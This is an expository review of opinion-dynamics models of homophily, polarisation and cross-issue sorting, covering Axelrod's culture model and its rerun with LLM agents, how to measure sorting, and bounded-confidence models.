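# Homophilous partner choice and cross-issue sorting of stances among LLM agents

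## Homophily, polarisation and sorting: the terms of the question

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's opinions change as they hear one another, and of the patterns that result across a population, such as consensus or a split into camps. Most of its models represent each person's opinion as a number and use a rule to update that number after a conversation. Many models include homophily, the tendency to choose partners who resemble oneself or to give such partners more weight. In recent years, researchers have begun to replace the numbers with large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from text and can write and answer arguments. Researchers can now ask an old question about LLM agents. If the agents can choose their own partners, will they divide into camps, and will the members of a camp come to agree on unrelated issues?

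### Agents, stances and the choice of partners

An LLM agent is a language model with a prompt, some record of what it has read, and a set of actions such as posting, replying or following. The prompt often contains a persona, or character description. The agent's stance is its position on one issue, which researchers usually code as a number from against to for. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one of five starting positions on a proposal, between −1 and 1, and described the position in its prompt with words such as "opposed" or "skeptical". They then represented the meaning of each later post numerically and scored the post by how much closer it was to a reference text for the proposal than to one against it. A stance in this sense is a property of what an agent writes, whether or not the agent has anything like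 a belief.

An interaction has two steps. In partner selection, an agent chooses whom to hear, follow or debate. In social influence, what its partners say may then change its stance. Probine and colleagues used a random graph to determine whose posts each agent could see, so agents could influence one another but could not choose their partners.

There are also practical reasons for opening the first step, one of which is to reduce the number of messages agents read. If n agents debate for T rounds and each reads all the others, that number grows as T times n squared. Ten agents, for example, read 270 messages in three rounds. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, limit consultation to at most one peer per round. A leading agent answers alone and consults a peer only if the probabilities behind its answer indicate low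 confidence. The first peer it consults is an opponent, whose job is to attack the answer.

In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to curb blind conformity, in which agents in the minority abandon their own reasoning to join the majority. They trained a separate selector to decide, for each pair of agents, whether one should read the other's answer. The selector compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning for similarity, but its training rewards correct final answers, so it can learn to favour similar or dissimilar peers, depending on which improves accuracy. A dispute over immigration has no answer key to train on, so the agents' own preferences about which peers to interact with may matter more.

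*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) describes agents that exchanged messages without any instruction to cooperate, and performed better when they communicated. Partner choice is also part of what researchers build when they simulate human society or create a social platform whose users are all LLM agents, because people on social platforms decide whom to follow.

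### Division on one issue and alignment across several

"Polarisation" has many meanings. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) return to four of these that political scientists distinguished in 1996. Dispersion is the spread of opinions on an issue, and bimodality is their concentration around two separate points. Constraint is how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on another. Consolidation is how closely opinions follow some other trait, such as party membership.

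Here polarisation will mean the division of a population into opposed camps on a single issue, which covers dispersion and bimodality. Cross-issue sorting will mean constraint: stances on different issues correlate across the population. (Political scientists also write of "partisan sorting", but by that they mean the match between issues and parties.)

An example keeps the two apart. Take 100 agents and two unrelated issues, A and B. On each issue 50 agents are for and 50 against. That much leaves open how the stances combine:

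| For both | Against both | For A, against B | Against A, for B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If "for" is +1 and "against" is −1, each issue has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation is the average product of an agent's two stances. Agents with matching stances contribute +1 and the others −1, which gives (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6 in the middle row. Someone who knew an agent's stance on A could guess its stance on B correctly 50, 80 and 100 per cent of the time in the three rows. Both issues are evenly split in every row, so measuring one issue at a time would show the same maximal polarisation in all three populations.

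Conversely, stances can be perfectly correlated when agents are hardly divided. If 98 agents support both proposals and two oppose both, the correlation is again 1.

When disagreements cut across each other, people who differ on one issue can still agree on another, but perfect sorting removes this common ground. In *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes*, Iannucci, Faqeeh and colleagues (2024) imagine eight people who each choose between two colours of tie, shirt and trousers, with an even split on every garment. If the three choices are independent, each person shares nothing with exactly one other. If the choices line up perfectly, each person shares nothing with four others and agrees with the remaining three about everything.

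Real populations can be divided on individual issues without much sorting across them. *Polarization of Climate Politics Results from Partisan Sorting* (2020) found that topics on Finnish Twitter around the 2019 election were polarised to varying degrees but mostly had little alignment with one another; climate and immigration were the main exception. Alignment had risen by the 2023 election. Iannucci and colleagues compared sets of three and of four issues, and the least aligned set in 2023 scored higher than the most aligned set in 2019. Their groups come from an algorithm that splits each topic's retweet network in two, so the result concerns who endorsed whom. The algorithm produces two groups whether or not users saw themselves as two camps.

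### How to measure sorting

With more than two issues, a researcher needs one figure for the whole. The simplest is the mean absolute pairwise correlation. K issues form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the measure is the average size of the correlation over those pairs:

mean |r| = [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ |r(k, l)|, summed over all pairs of issues k < l.

The absolute value is needed because the direction of the coding is arbitrary. Rewording a survey item from "ban" to "permit" reverses the sign of the correlation without changing anyone's stance.

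Another measure is the share of total variance that lies along the first principal component, the direction in the space of all issues along which agents differ most. Starnini and colleagues likewise describe maximal constraint as opinions that fall along one direction. When stances on each issue are scaled to the same variance, the share equals the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by K. For two issues this is (1 + |r|)/2, so the populations in the example score 50, 80 and 100 per cent.

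The lowest possible share is 1/K, where K is the number of issues, so comparing studies with different numbers of issues can mislead. If every pair of issues correlates at 0.6, the share is 80 per cent with two issues and 64 per cent with ten.

Both measures also need a baseline for chance, since even unrelated stances almost never have a correlation of exactly zero in a finite population. One way to get this baseline is to shuffle the stances on each issue randomly among the agents, separately for each issue, and compute the measure again. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the distribution to expect if the issues were unrelated. Iannucci and colleagues use a null model of this kind, which preserves the size of every opinion group and destroys only the links between issues.

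The shuffle test is needed because chance alone can produce sizeable correlations in small populations. Shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1), where N is the number of agents. For 100 agents that is about 0.10, so the example's correlation of 0.6 is six standard deviations from zero. For ten agents it is 0.33, so a correlation of 0.3 between two issues would be unremarkable. Experiments with LLM agents often use populations closer to the smaller size, because every agent costs money to run. The shuffle test deals only with chance. If the researchers' personas paired the stances at the outset, the correlation will pass the test before any agent has spoken, and only a comparison with the starting state can show what the discussion added.

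Iannucci and colleagues point out that an average over pairs of issues can miss some sorting. If the earlier unsorted population, with 25 agents in each combination of stances on A and B, also has an issue C that an agent favours exactly when its stances on A and B match, every pair of issues has a correlation of 0. Yet any two stances determine the third, and only four of the eight possible combinations occur. Iannucci and colleagues' measure detects such patterns because it compares the groups on each issue with the groups that all the other issues jointly define. The pairwise average is still a sensible first measure for camps whose members agree on every issue, since such camps produce correlations between pairs of issues.

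Whichever measure a study uses, it should also report dispersion, because correlation does not depend on scale. If all stances in the middle row of the table were divided by 100, every agent would be within 0.01 of neutral, but the correlation would still be 0.6 and the share on the first component would not change. If all agents held exactly the same stance, the correlation would be undefined (zero divided by zero). When their stances are almost identical, the correlation may reflect little besides errors made by the program that scored the posts.

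### Three rules for changing an opinion

The classical models differ mainly in their update rule. In the example used for all of them, agent 1 has a stance of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and its two contacts, agents 2 and 3, have stances of 0.2 and −0.4.

**DeGroot averaging.** Each agent moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and those of its contacts:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t), where the weights of each agent sum to 1.

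If agent 1 gives itself a weight of 0.5 and each contact 0.25, its new stance is 0.4 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.35. If every agent can influence every other, directly or through other agents, and each keeps some weight on its own stance, repeated averaging leads to consensus.

The warning about dispersion matters while opinions are still converging. In *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics*, Musco, Ugander and colleagues (2021) prove that under mild conditions the remaining differences of opinion settle into a pattern that depends only on the network, not on the initial opinions. Differences on two issues on the same network must therefore settle into the same pattern or into mirror images.

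An example with four agents in two close pairs shows that a population can be perfectly sorted, as measured by the correlation between issues, while barely disagreeing. Each agent gives a weight of 0.45 to itself, 0.45 to its partner and 0.05 to each member of the other pair. The stances start at 1, 0, 0, −1 on issue A and 0, 1, −1, 0 on issue B, so the correlation is 0. After one step, the stances on both issues are 0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4, and the correlation is 1. After ten steps the correlation is still 1, but the stances have shrunk to about 0.05 on either side of zero.

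**Friedkin-Johnsen.** This rule adds an attachment to the initial opinion:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λ) xᵢ(0).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how open an agent is to others, and in the full model it can differ between agents. With λ = 0.6 and a starting opinion of 0.8, agent 1 moves to 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.53. The second term stays the same at every step, so disagreement can last indefinitely even on a connected network.

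**Bounded confidence.** Here agents influence each other only if their opinions differ by no more than a threshold ε. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch version two agents meet at random and, if they are close enough, each moves a fraction μ of the distance towards the other:

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + μ [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)], and likewise for j.

Agents 1 and 2 start at 0.8 and 0.2. This distance of 0.6 is within the threshold ε = 0.7, so with μ = 0.25 they move to 0.65 and 0.35. If agent 1 had met agent 3, which is 1.2 away, neither would have moved. In the Hegselmann-Krause version, all agents update at once, and each moves to the plain average of everyone within its threshold, including itself. From the same starting positions, agent 1 moves to 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2, because agent 3, at −0.4, is outside its threshold.

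A low threshold ε can leave separate clusters that no longer affect one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, with evenly spread starting opinions and a very large population, the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule leads to complete consensus once ε exceeds 0.5.

Models of continuous opinions usually represent homophily through bounded confidence, in which agents still meet dissimilar partners but are not influenced by them. Probine and colleagues use a softer variant, in which a contact's weight shrinks exponentially with the distance between the two opinions, and they say explicitly that they mean the weighting of influence, not the choice of partners. The two are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same clusters, but an experiment on free partner choice must distinguish them. An agent that seeks out opponents and then ignores them has not made a homophilous choice, unlike one that never meets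 them.

Researchers disagree about how well a threshold describes people. In work that Starnini and colleagues review, Chacoma and Zanette found that whether one person gave way to another depended on the difference in their confidence, not the distance between their opinions. Balietti and colleagues, who studied views on the redistribution of wealth, found that people moved more towards a peer to whom they felt close. Whether a threshold describes LLM agents also needs to be tested.

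### Why linked agents resemble each other

If agents who follow each other hold similar stances after many rounds of discussion, that does not show that they persuaded one another. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain why with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian, the child being asked, might say yes because Joey's example inspires him, which is influence. Or the two may have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because both love roller-coasters and the same taste for thrills leads them to jump. Both of these are cases of selection. Or they may both be standing on a bridge that is about to collapse, a common cause unrelated to their friendship.

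Stopping Joey would tend to stop Ian only if Joey influences Ian. Shalizi and Thomas prove that influence cannot in general be distinguished from selection on a hidden trait by observation alone. Joey's past behaviour carries information about his hidden trait and, because friends tend to share the trait, about Ian's too. Ian's trait drives what Ian does next, so Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour even if neither has ever affected the other. Shalizi and Thomas confirm this in a simulated network where ties form more readily between people with similar hidden traits and nobody influences anybody. The past behaviour of a person's contacts still predicts that person's later behaviour. Distinguishing influence from selection therefore requires measuring the hidden trait, making strong assumptions, or intervening.

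*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes confounding by homophily and by shared environment as "nearly ubiquitous" in research on social networks. LLM agents that all run on one base model have an extreme form of shared environment, since the model's training may push their stances in the same direction before they read each other's messages.

Studies of agent networks face the same difficulty. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) measured how similar the posts of LLM agents were within communities of followers, and then had to consider whether the agents were already alike when they followed each other or became alike afterwards. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) separated the two processes. Its agents first formed ties with others whose writing had a similar gender score,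 and later adjusted their own writing to that of their peers.

Researchers can restart a population of LLM agents from the same state as often as the budget allows, which they cannot do with people. They can let the agents choose partners in one run and assign partners at random in another, then compare the two to see the effect of selection. In a third run, a solo control, they can remove the peers and ask the same agents the same questions at the same intervals to see how far stances drift without social influence.

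### What the prediction needs

The prediction that homophilous agents will sort across issues depends first on how agents choose partners. They must prefer similar partners, and the choice must carry over from one issue to the next. If an agent picks one set of allies to discuss climate and another to discuss taxes, nothing ties its two stances together. Sorting can start when an agent chooses a partner for agreement on one issue and then hears that partner's views on another, as in Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of culture. But homophily does not determine which stances end up together. In a perfectly balanced population, supporters of stance A hear as much for stance B as against it, so the process needs a local imbalance to amplify, perhaps an accidental one.

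The partners must then have some influence on an agent's stances. Without it, agents may segregate into like-minded neighbourhoods, but each keeps the stances it began with, so sorting, the correlation between stances across the population, does not increase.

Finally, sorting requires that enough disagreement survive. Influence works against this because each act of persuasion also narrows the gap between two agents. In the DeGroot example, alignment became complete just as the differences were fading. Classical models preserve disagreement with stubborn agents or thresholds. Agents that run on the same language model are also drawn together by their shared training, and if this pull is strong, they may converge on every issue before any camps form.

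## Axelrod's model of culture and its rerun with LLM agents

In *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997, reprinted in his book *The Complexity of Cooperation*), the political scientist Robert Axelrod modeled how people who agree about one thing begin to influence each other about another. Most earlier models of social influence could not represent this because they treated each opinion or habit separately. Axelrod wanted to know why differences persist if people become more alike when they interact. His model is also relevant to sorting, because unrelated traits can end up occurring together in it.

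### One encounter at a time

By "culture" Axelrod means anything people can pick up from one another, from religion to style of dress. An agent's culture is a list of F features, and each feature has one of q possible traits. With five features and ten traits, a culture is a string of five digits, such as 87254. A hundred agents sit at fixed places on a ten-by-ten grid. They start with random traits and can interact only with the agents next to them (four for most agents, fewer at the edges). The program then repeats three steps:

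1. It picks an agent at random, and one of that agent's neighbours at random.
2. It lets the two interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they agree.
3. If they interact, the first agent copies the neighbour's trait on one feature where they differ, which the program picks at random.

Suppose the first agent has the culture 87254 and its neighbour has 87219. They match on three of five features, so they interact with probability 0.6. If they do, the first agent copies its neighbour's fourth or fifth trait. Say it copies the fourth and becomes 87214. They now match on four features, so they will interact with probability 0.8 the next time the program picks them. One more interaction would make them identical. The change may also make the first agent less similar to another neighbour, for instance one with a 5 in fourth place.

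If agents had only one feature, nothing in this model would change, because neighbours who agree would have nothing to copy and neighbours who disagree would never interact. So every change of stance on one issue depends on agreement about another. Axelrod recalls an example of opinion by association from his schooldays. He rang a fire station to ask about a plan for police officers and firefighters to learn some of each other's skills, and the man who answered said, "I don't know much about it, but we're all against it down here."

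In Axelrod's model, however, the program rather than the agent picks a neighbour at random, and similarity affects only whether a trait passes between the two. A reviewer for the *American Political Science Review* complained that in the model "No one makes choices." The model therefore represents homophily only in a loose sense, closer to ignoring unlike neighbours than to seeking out similar ones.

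### How many cultures survive

Change stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. Axelrod then counted the remaining regions, or connected blocks of agents with the same culture. In his sample run, with five features and ten traits, three regions remained after about 81,000 events, and two of them were small. Across 100 such runs the median was also three, but 14 per cent ended with a single region and 10 per cent with more than six.

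He then varied F and q, with ten runs for each combination. The average number of surviving regions was:

| Traits per feature (q) | 5 features | 10 features | 15 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

More traits per feature lead to more diversity, but more features lead to more uniformity, which Axelrod had not expected. Both results follow from the chance that two neighbours initially have nothing in common, which is (1 − 1/q)^F for F features with q traits each. With five features, this chance is 33 per cent for five traits, 59 per cent for ten and 71 per cent for fifteen. With ten traits, going from five features to fifteen lowers it from 59 to 21 per cent. Each extra feature gives neighbours another chance to share a trait, and one shared trait is enough for copying to begin.

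Agents with more neighbours also ended up more alike. Averaged over the nine combinations in the table, 3.4 regions remained when agents had four neighbours, 2.5 when they had eight and 1.5 when they had twelve. An agent on a social platform can reach almost anyone, so this result suggests that diversity is less likely to last there unless agents narrow their own contacts.

With five features and fifteen traits, the number of regions rose to about 23 as the grid grew to 12 by 12, then fell to about two at 100 by 100. Axelrod attributed the fall to the much longer time that large grids take to settle. In that time, traits spread far enough to give neighbours from two incompatible cultures something in common, and the border between them starts to dissolve.

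### When every feature is for or against

Suppose every feature is a stance with two values, for and against, so that q = 2. Once change has stopped, neighbours agree on either every issue or none. Neighbours who agree on none must hold exactly opposite profiles, because each issue has only two sides.

If an agent has profile P, each of its neighbours has either P or its exact opposite. The same is true of their neighbours, because reversing a profile twice restores it. Neighbour links connect every agent on the grid, so every agent must have either P or its opposite. Axelrod notes this limit of two cultures in a footnote.

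If only P survives, the population has reached consensus. If both profiles survive, sorting is perfect. Every pair of issues has a correlation of +1 or −1, and anyone who knows one of an agent's stances can deduce the rest. The sizes of the camps don't affect sorting, but they do affect dispersion. With stances coded as +1 and −1, and a share p of the agents in one camp, the variance on every issue is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for equal camps and about 0.04 for a split of 99 to 1.

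Chance determines which stances end up together. With two issues, the surviving camps may be "for both" and "against both", or the two mixed profiles, and the rules favour neither pairing. With five issues, there are 16 possible pairs of opposite camps. The signed correlation between two issues, averaged over many runs, would therefore be near zero even if every run were perfectly sorted, so sorting has to be measured within each run. Axelrod similarly warned that when traits correlate across regions in real societies, it does not follow that they naturally belong together.

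When stances have two possible values, Axelrod's model usually ends in consensus unless there are only two issues. Barbosa and Fontanari (2009), in *Culture-area relation in Axelrod's model for culture dissemination*, averaged at least 1,000 runs for each setting. With two features and two traits per feature, very large grids ended with an average of 1.66 cultures. Each run can end with only one or two cultures, so about two-thirds must have ended with opposite camps and a third with consensus. With three features, a single culture takes over as the grid grows if each feature has fewer than 16 traits, and Barbosa and Fontanari expect the same pattern with a higher limit for more features. Two-valued stances are far below that limit. Even on Axelrod's small grid, runs with five features and five traits per feature always ended in one region, and two traits should make agreement easier still.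 Barbosa and Fontanari doubt there is any intuitive reason why two features behave differently from three.

So the plain model mostly predicts agreement in a population that debates several yes-or-no issues, and any disagreement that remains must be perfectly sorted across those issues.

### More than two answers to a question

The argument for two profiles fails once a feature has three or more traits, because there are then many ways for two cultures to differ on every feature. For example, three regions in a row could have the cultures 111, 222 and 133. This state is stable because neighboring regions share no traits. But the first and third regions share a trait on the first feature and differ on the other two, so knowing that an agent has a 1 on the first feature isn't enough to tell whether it has a 1 or a 3 on the second.

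With enough traits, sorting may almost vanish. Barbosa and Fontanari found that with three features and 16 traits per feature, all 4,096 possible cultures coexist on a very large grid. On smaller grids, the number of cultures was only somewhat lower than random assignment would give. If agents are spread fairly evenly over all the combinations, the population is as diverse as it can be, but knowing an agent's trait on one feature barely helps to predict its traits on the others.

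A few large camps appear only between these extremes. Campos, Reia and Fontanari (2025), in *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model*, simulated the original model with two features. With up to five traits per feature, large blocks of different cultures coexisted, and at five the largest block held about 40 per cent of the agents. At six traits, the population broke into many small fragments.

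One two-sided issue can also organise all the others. In *Polarization inhibits the phase transition of Axelrod's model*, Gracia-Lázaro, Brigatti and colleagues (2021) gave agents ten features, one with two possible values and nine with many. Early in each run, the split on the two-valued feature barely moved, while agreement on the rest grew, mostly among agents on the same side of the split. The outcome depended on the network. On a square grid, a random half of the agents does not form one large connected group, so when the other features had very many possible values, the population froze into fragments and the two largest cultures covered only about 10 per cent of it. On a random network with the same number of links per agent, each side did form a large connected group, which then converged internally, and the two largest cultures covered nearly 90 per cent of the population.

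Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues measured the sizes of the cultures, not the association between features. But two internally uniform camps divided by one issue are close to what political scientists mean by constraint, and the only requirement was a network in which like-minded agents could all reach one another. On square grids the effect depended on size, since larger grids needed more traits to prevent a single culture from taking over.

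### Random drift and the freedom to leave

In all these runs, an agent changes only by copying another agent. Axelrod knew that people also change for no apparent reason, and a journal reviewer asked him to add such "cultural drift" to the model. He tried, found the results too complicated to explain, and left the problem to others.

Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues added drift to the model in *Global culture* (2003) by letting traits change at random at a fixed rate. Suppose two camps hold opposite stances on all five issues. Without drift, the border between them can never move, because agents on either side have nothing in common. If an agent at the border switches its stance on one issue at random, it now agrees with its neighbour across the border on one issue in five and may go on to copy another. Most of these changes are undone, because the agent still shares four stances with its own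 camp, which tends to pull it back, but given enough time some of them move the border.

When neighbouring cultures are compatible, the larger one is more likely to survive. Axelrod considered six agents in a row, four with one culture and two with another that differs in a single feature. Only the border between the cultures can move, and it is equally likely to move either way, so it follows a random walk until one culture disappears. The larger culture survives with probability 4/6, even though no agent prefers the majority, because the border starts closer to the minority's end of the row.

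Slow drift therefore tends to produce a single culture. Fast drift produces disorder, because new random changes arrive before the population has absorbed the old ones. *Cultural transmission and optimization dynamics* puts the boundary where the average time between changes roughly equals the time the population needs to settle. Increasing the number of traits from 5 to 50 barely shifted this boundary, although the number of traits was very important in Axelrod's table.

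Very large populations settle so slowly that any rate of drift is fast by comparison. They remain diverse, but *Binary and Multivariate Stochastic Models of Consensus Formation* explains that noise sustains this diversity and the cultures never stop changing. This kind of diversity is a poor basis for sorting because random changes that affect each feature separately weaken the correlations between features. Campos and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents copied imprecisely on a continuous scale. The errors helped one culture to dominate on small grids, while populations on larger grids often failed to settle.

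*Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) recounts how the fragility of Axelrod's original result led physicists to look for the smallest change that would make it survive noise. The change most relevant to partner choice is in *Homophily, Cultural Drift and the Co-Evolution of Cultural Groups* (2007), by Centola, González-Avella and colleagues. Their agents can drop a neighbour with whom they have nothing in common and link to someone else, so the network changes along with the culture. For some combinations of features and traits, distinct groups then survive drift, because once two groups have no links between them, an accidental agreement between their members can't lead them to influence each other.

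In *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011), Flache and Macy protected diversity in another way, by letting several neighbours influence an agent at once. An agent that changes by accident is then under the combined influence of its group, so the change seldom spreads. They concluded that groups may preserve global diversity by discouraging innovation among their members.

LLM agents are likely to meet the conditions of these later models more often than those of the original. They usually generate text with some randomness, which is a source of drift. On a simulated platform, they can often unfollow one another, and they read several posts before they write. Such agents are more likely to stay divided under the later models than under Axelrod's rules. However, drift in the later models has no preferred direction, while the prior that agents share through a base model may push their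 drift in one direction.

### The same grid with language models

In *YuLan-OneSim*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) reran Axelrod's model with LLM agents to check whether the YuLan-OneSim simulator gave reliable results. The simulator uses an LLM to turn a user's ordinary-language description of a social situation into working code. Wang and colleagues placed 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid, with five features and five traits each, and let LLMs decide the interactions between neighbours based on the agents' profiles.

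Wang and colleagues tracked two measures over 100 rounds. Local convergence is the average share of features on which neighbours agree. "Global polarization", despite its name, is the number of cultural regions divided by the number of agents. Local convergence passed 0.50 by round 60 and kept rising slowly. Global polarization fell at first and then levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.40, with some fluctuation after round 40. They concluded that the run reproduced Axelrod's central finding that neighbours become alike while the population as a whole stays diverse.

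The match is weaker than that, because an index of 0.35 to 0.40 on this grid means 35 to 40 regions, whereas Axelrod's table gives an average of 1.0 regions for five features and five traits. His agents become uniform at these settings, so a faithful replication should have ended with an index of 0.01.

The LLM agents may have been less willing to copy than agents under Axelrod's rule, or the run may have been too short. Axelrod's sample run, though it used ten traits, needed about 810 events per agent before change stopped. If each LLM agent took one turn per round, it had 100 events. After 200 events per agent, Axelrod's grid was still at an early stage, and its larger regions had only four or five agents. The continuing rise in local convergence also suggests that the LLM population had not finished changing. Running the LLM agents for longer, and Axelrod's rule for the same number of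 turns, would show which explanation is right.

The experiment assumed homophily, as Axelrod's model had, so it also did not test whether LLM agents prefer similar partners. The scenario specified that the probability of interaction increases with cultural similarity, and the grid limited each agent to a few assigned neighbours. The LLMs added their own way of applying the assumption.

*Decoupling Openness and Connectivity* (2025), an anonymous follow-up that uses the simulator's code, describes its prompts in more detail. It is a conference submission with only three runs per condition, so its numbers should be treated with caution. Its 100 agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had five features (music, food, fashion, politics and leisure) with ten traits each. The prompt told each agent that it was in a simulation based on Axelrod's model and listed possible partners with their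 similarity scores. The paper describes partner choice both as the LLM's decision and as a draw from a formula that gives most weight to partners who share half the agent's traits, whereas Axelrod's probability keeps rising with similarity. An LLM that has read about Axelrod in training could behave as he described because the prompt names him and lists similarity scores, even if it has no preference of its own.

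The follow-up also varied the agents' personalities. Some prompts described a conservative agent that adopts new traits only from very similar partners, and others an open agent that embraces change. After 50 steps with four neighbours per agent, the most common trait on each feature was held by an average of 28 per cent of the conservative agents and 44 per cent of the open ones. This shows that the agents followed their instructions about when to change, but not how they would choose without instructions. Neither experiment included a run without the similarity rule.

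### Why a count of regions cannot show sorting

Suppose the grid has two for-or-against issues and four square regions of 25 agents. In one population, each region holds a different one of the four possible profiles: for both, against both, and the two mixed ones. In another, two diagonally opposite regions are for both and the other two are against both. Each population has four regions, so the index is 0.04 in both, but the correlation between the issues is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Local convergence barely distinguishes them either. If regions that disagree on both issues are diagonally opposite in the first population, local convergence is 0.94 there and 0.89 in the second, so the perfectly sorted population scores slightly lower.

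An average also hides the all-or-nothing pattern that the two-profile argument depends on. A local convergence of 0.50 could mean that half of all neighbouring pairs are identical and the other half share nothing, or that most pairs share two or three features out of five. The follow-up's measure, the average share of the most common trait, has the same limitation as any measure that treats each feature separately.

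To find sorting, the researchers would have to compare features across agents. Traits are unordered categories, so an ordinary correlation would not work, but the researchers could measure how much better than chance an agent's trait on one feature predicts its trait on another. They would then need to compare the result with the same measure for shuffled profiles and for the start of the run. With only a few large regions, some association is likely to appear by chance.

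Even a strong association would be harder to interpret than in Axelrod's model. His traits are meaningless digits, so only copying can bring a 7 on one feature together with a 2 on another. The follow-up's traits have names such as "jazz" and "mediterranean", and agents are prompted to consider how well a new trait fits their existing identity. If the model has learned from its training text that certain tastes go together, agents anywhere on the grid could assemble the same combinations. Replacing the names with arbitrary labels in a second run would show how much of the association came from copying between neighbours.

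## Models with continuous opinions: when homophily aligns issues and when it does not

In Axelrod's model, an agent can only copy a partner's trait or keep its own, but in models with numerical stances it can also move part of the way towards a partner or become more extreme than either of them was. Several of these models end in sorted camps, but for different reasons, and homophily alone produces this sorting in only some of them.

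### Clusters that line up by chance

Under bounded confidence, agents influence each other only if their opinions are close enough. The simplest way to extend this rule to several issues is to give each issue its own threshold. An agent may then listen to one set of agents about taxes and another about immigration, and the issues never affect each other. Tan and Cheong (2017), in *Cross-Issue Solidarity and Truth Convergence in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 200 agents under this rule, with opinions between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.1. In one run, the agents formed three clusters on the first issue and four on the second. All twelve combinations occurred, and an agent's cluster on one issue was almost no help in predicting its cluster on the other.

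Under a stricter rule, agents listen only to those who are close to them on every issue. Each agent then listens to the same people on all issues, and the members of a cluster come to share a position on each one. How strongly two issues correlate across the population depends on where the clusters happen to lie. If there are only two clusters and they differ on both issues, the correlation is always +1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points. With more clusters, the correlation is usually weaker.

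For clusters of equal size, it is possible to work out how much weaker. Let K now stand for the number of clusters, and let aₖ and bₖ be the positions of cluster k on two issues, rescaled so that each set of positions has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. The correlation across agents is then

r = (1/K) Σ aₖbₖ.

Suppose the clusters' positions on one issue are independent of their positions on the other, so that every way of matching the b positions to the a positions is equally likely. Squaring the sum gives two kinds of terms:

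- The K terms aₖ²bₖ² add up to K on average, because the mean of bₖ² is 1 and the aₖ² add up to K.
- The cross terms aₖbₖaₗbₗ, for different clusters k and l, add up to K/(K − 1) on average. The b positions sum to zero, so the product of two different ones averages −1/(K − 1). For the same reason, the products aₖaₗ add up to −K.

Dividing the total by K² gives

E[r²] = (1/K²) × [K + K/(K − 1)] = 1/(K − 1).

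The expected squared correlation is 1 for two clusters, 0.5 for three and 0.1 for eleven. Taking square roots gives typical correlation sizes of 1, 0.71 and 0.32.

This is the earlier formula for shuffled stances, with clusters in place of agents, and it reveals a weakness of the shuffle test. If 100 agents have settled into three clusters, shuffling their stances individually gives chance correlations of around 0.10. But the agents in each cluster moved together, so there are only three independent observations, and a chance correlation of 0.7 would be ordinary. A single run that ends in two or three clusters therefore can't show that the issues are linked. Repeated runs can show a link, because chance alignment would change sign from run to run, with supporters of a carbon tax favouring open borders in some runs and opposing them in others.

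The formula can be inaccurate when clusters differ in size, because a few large ones dominate the correlation and the whole set usually behaves like a smaller number of clusters. Bounded confidence also keeps clusters apart, so their positions aren't fully independent. For example, four equal clusters at the corners of a square have a correlation of zero, but the formula gives an average squared correlation of 0.33 for four clusters. The formula doesn't apply if each issue has its own threshold, as in the run with twelve combinations, because no cluster spans both issues.

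When Tan and Cheong required closeness on every issue, 1,000 agents with a threshold of 0.1 formed an average of 3.9 clusters on one issue, 14.2 on two and 61.6 on three. If the clusters were equal in size and independently placed, 14 of them would typically produce a correlation of only about 0.28 between two issues. With ten issues, almost every agent was alone, because hardly any two started close on all ten. Requiring closeness on many issues at once therefore splits agents into many small groups, and their stances are unlikely to line up strongly across issues.

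Tan and Cheong also tried a more tolerant rule, in which agreement on one issue widens the threshold on the others. When the threshold widened by a factor of 2.5, runs with two issues produced an average of 2.7 clusters, few enough that stances on the two issues could align strongly by chance. When it widened by a factor of 3.25, nearly every run ended in consensus. Strong sorting under this rule therefore depends on a fairly narrow range of tolerance.

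The outcome also depends on how agents judge similarity. *An agent-based model of multi-dimensional opinion dynamics and opinion alignment* (Schweighofer, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2020) first used the ordinary distance between opinions on two issues. A wide threshold for interaction led to consensus in the middle, and a narrow one led to a large central cluster with smaller ones scattered around it. By this measure, an agent at (0.1, 0.1) is equally far from agents at (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.1, −0.1), although the first supports both proposals, as it does, and the second opposes both. A second version of the model therefore compared only the direction of agents' opinions. Agents interacted if the angle between their opinions was at most 90 degrees, and they turned towards each other without becoming more or less extreme.

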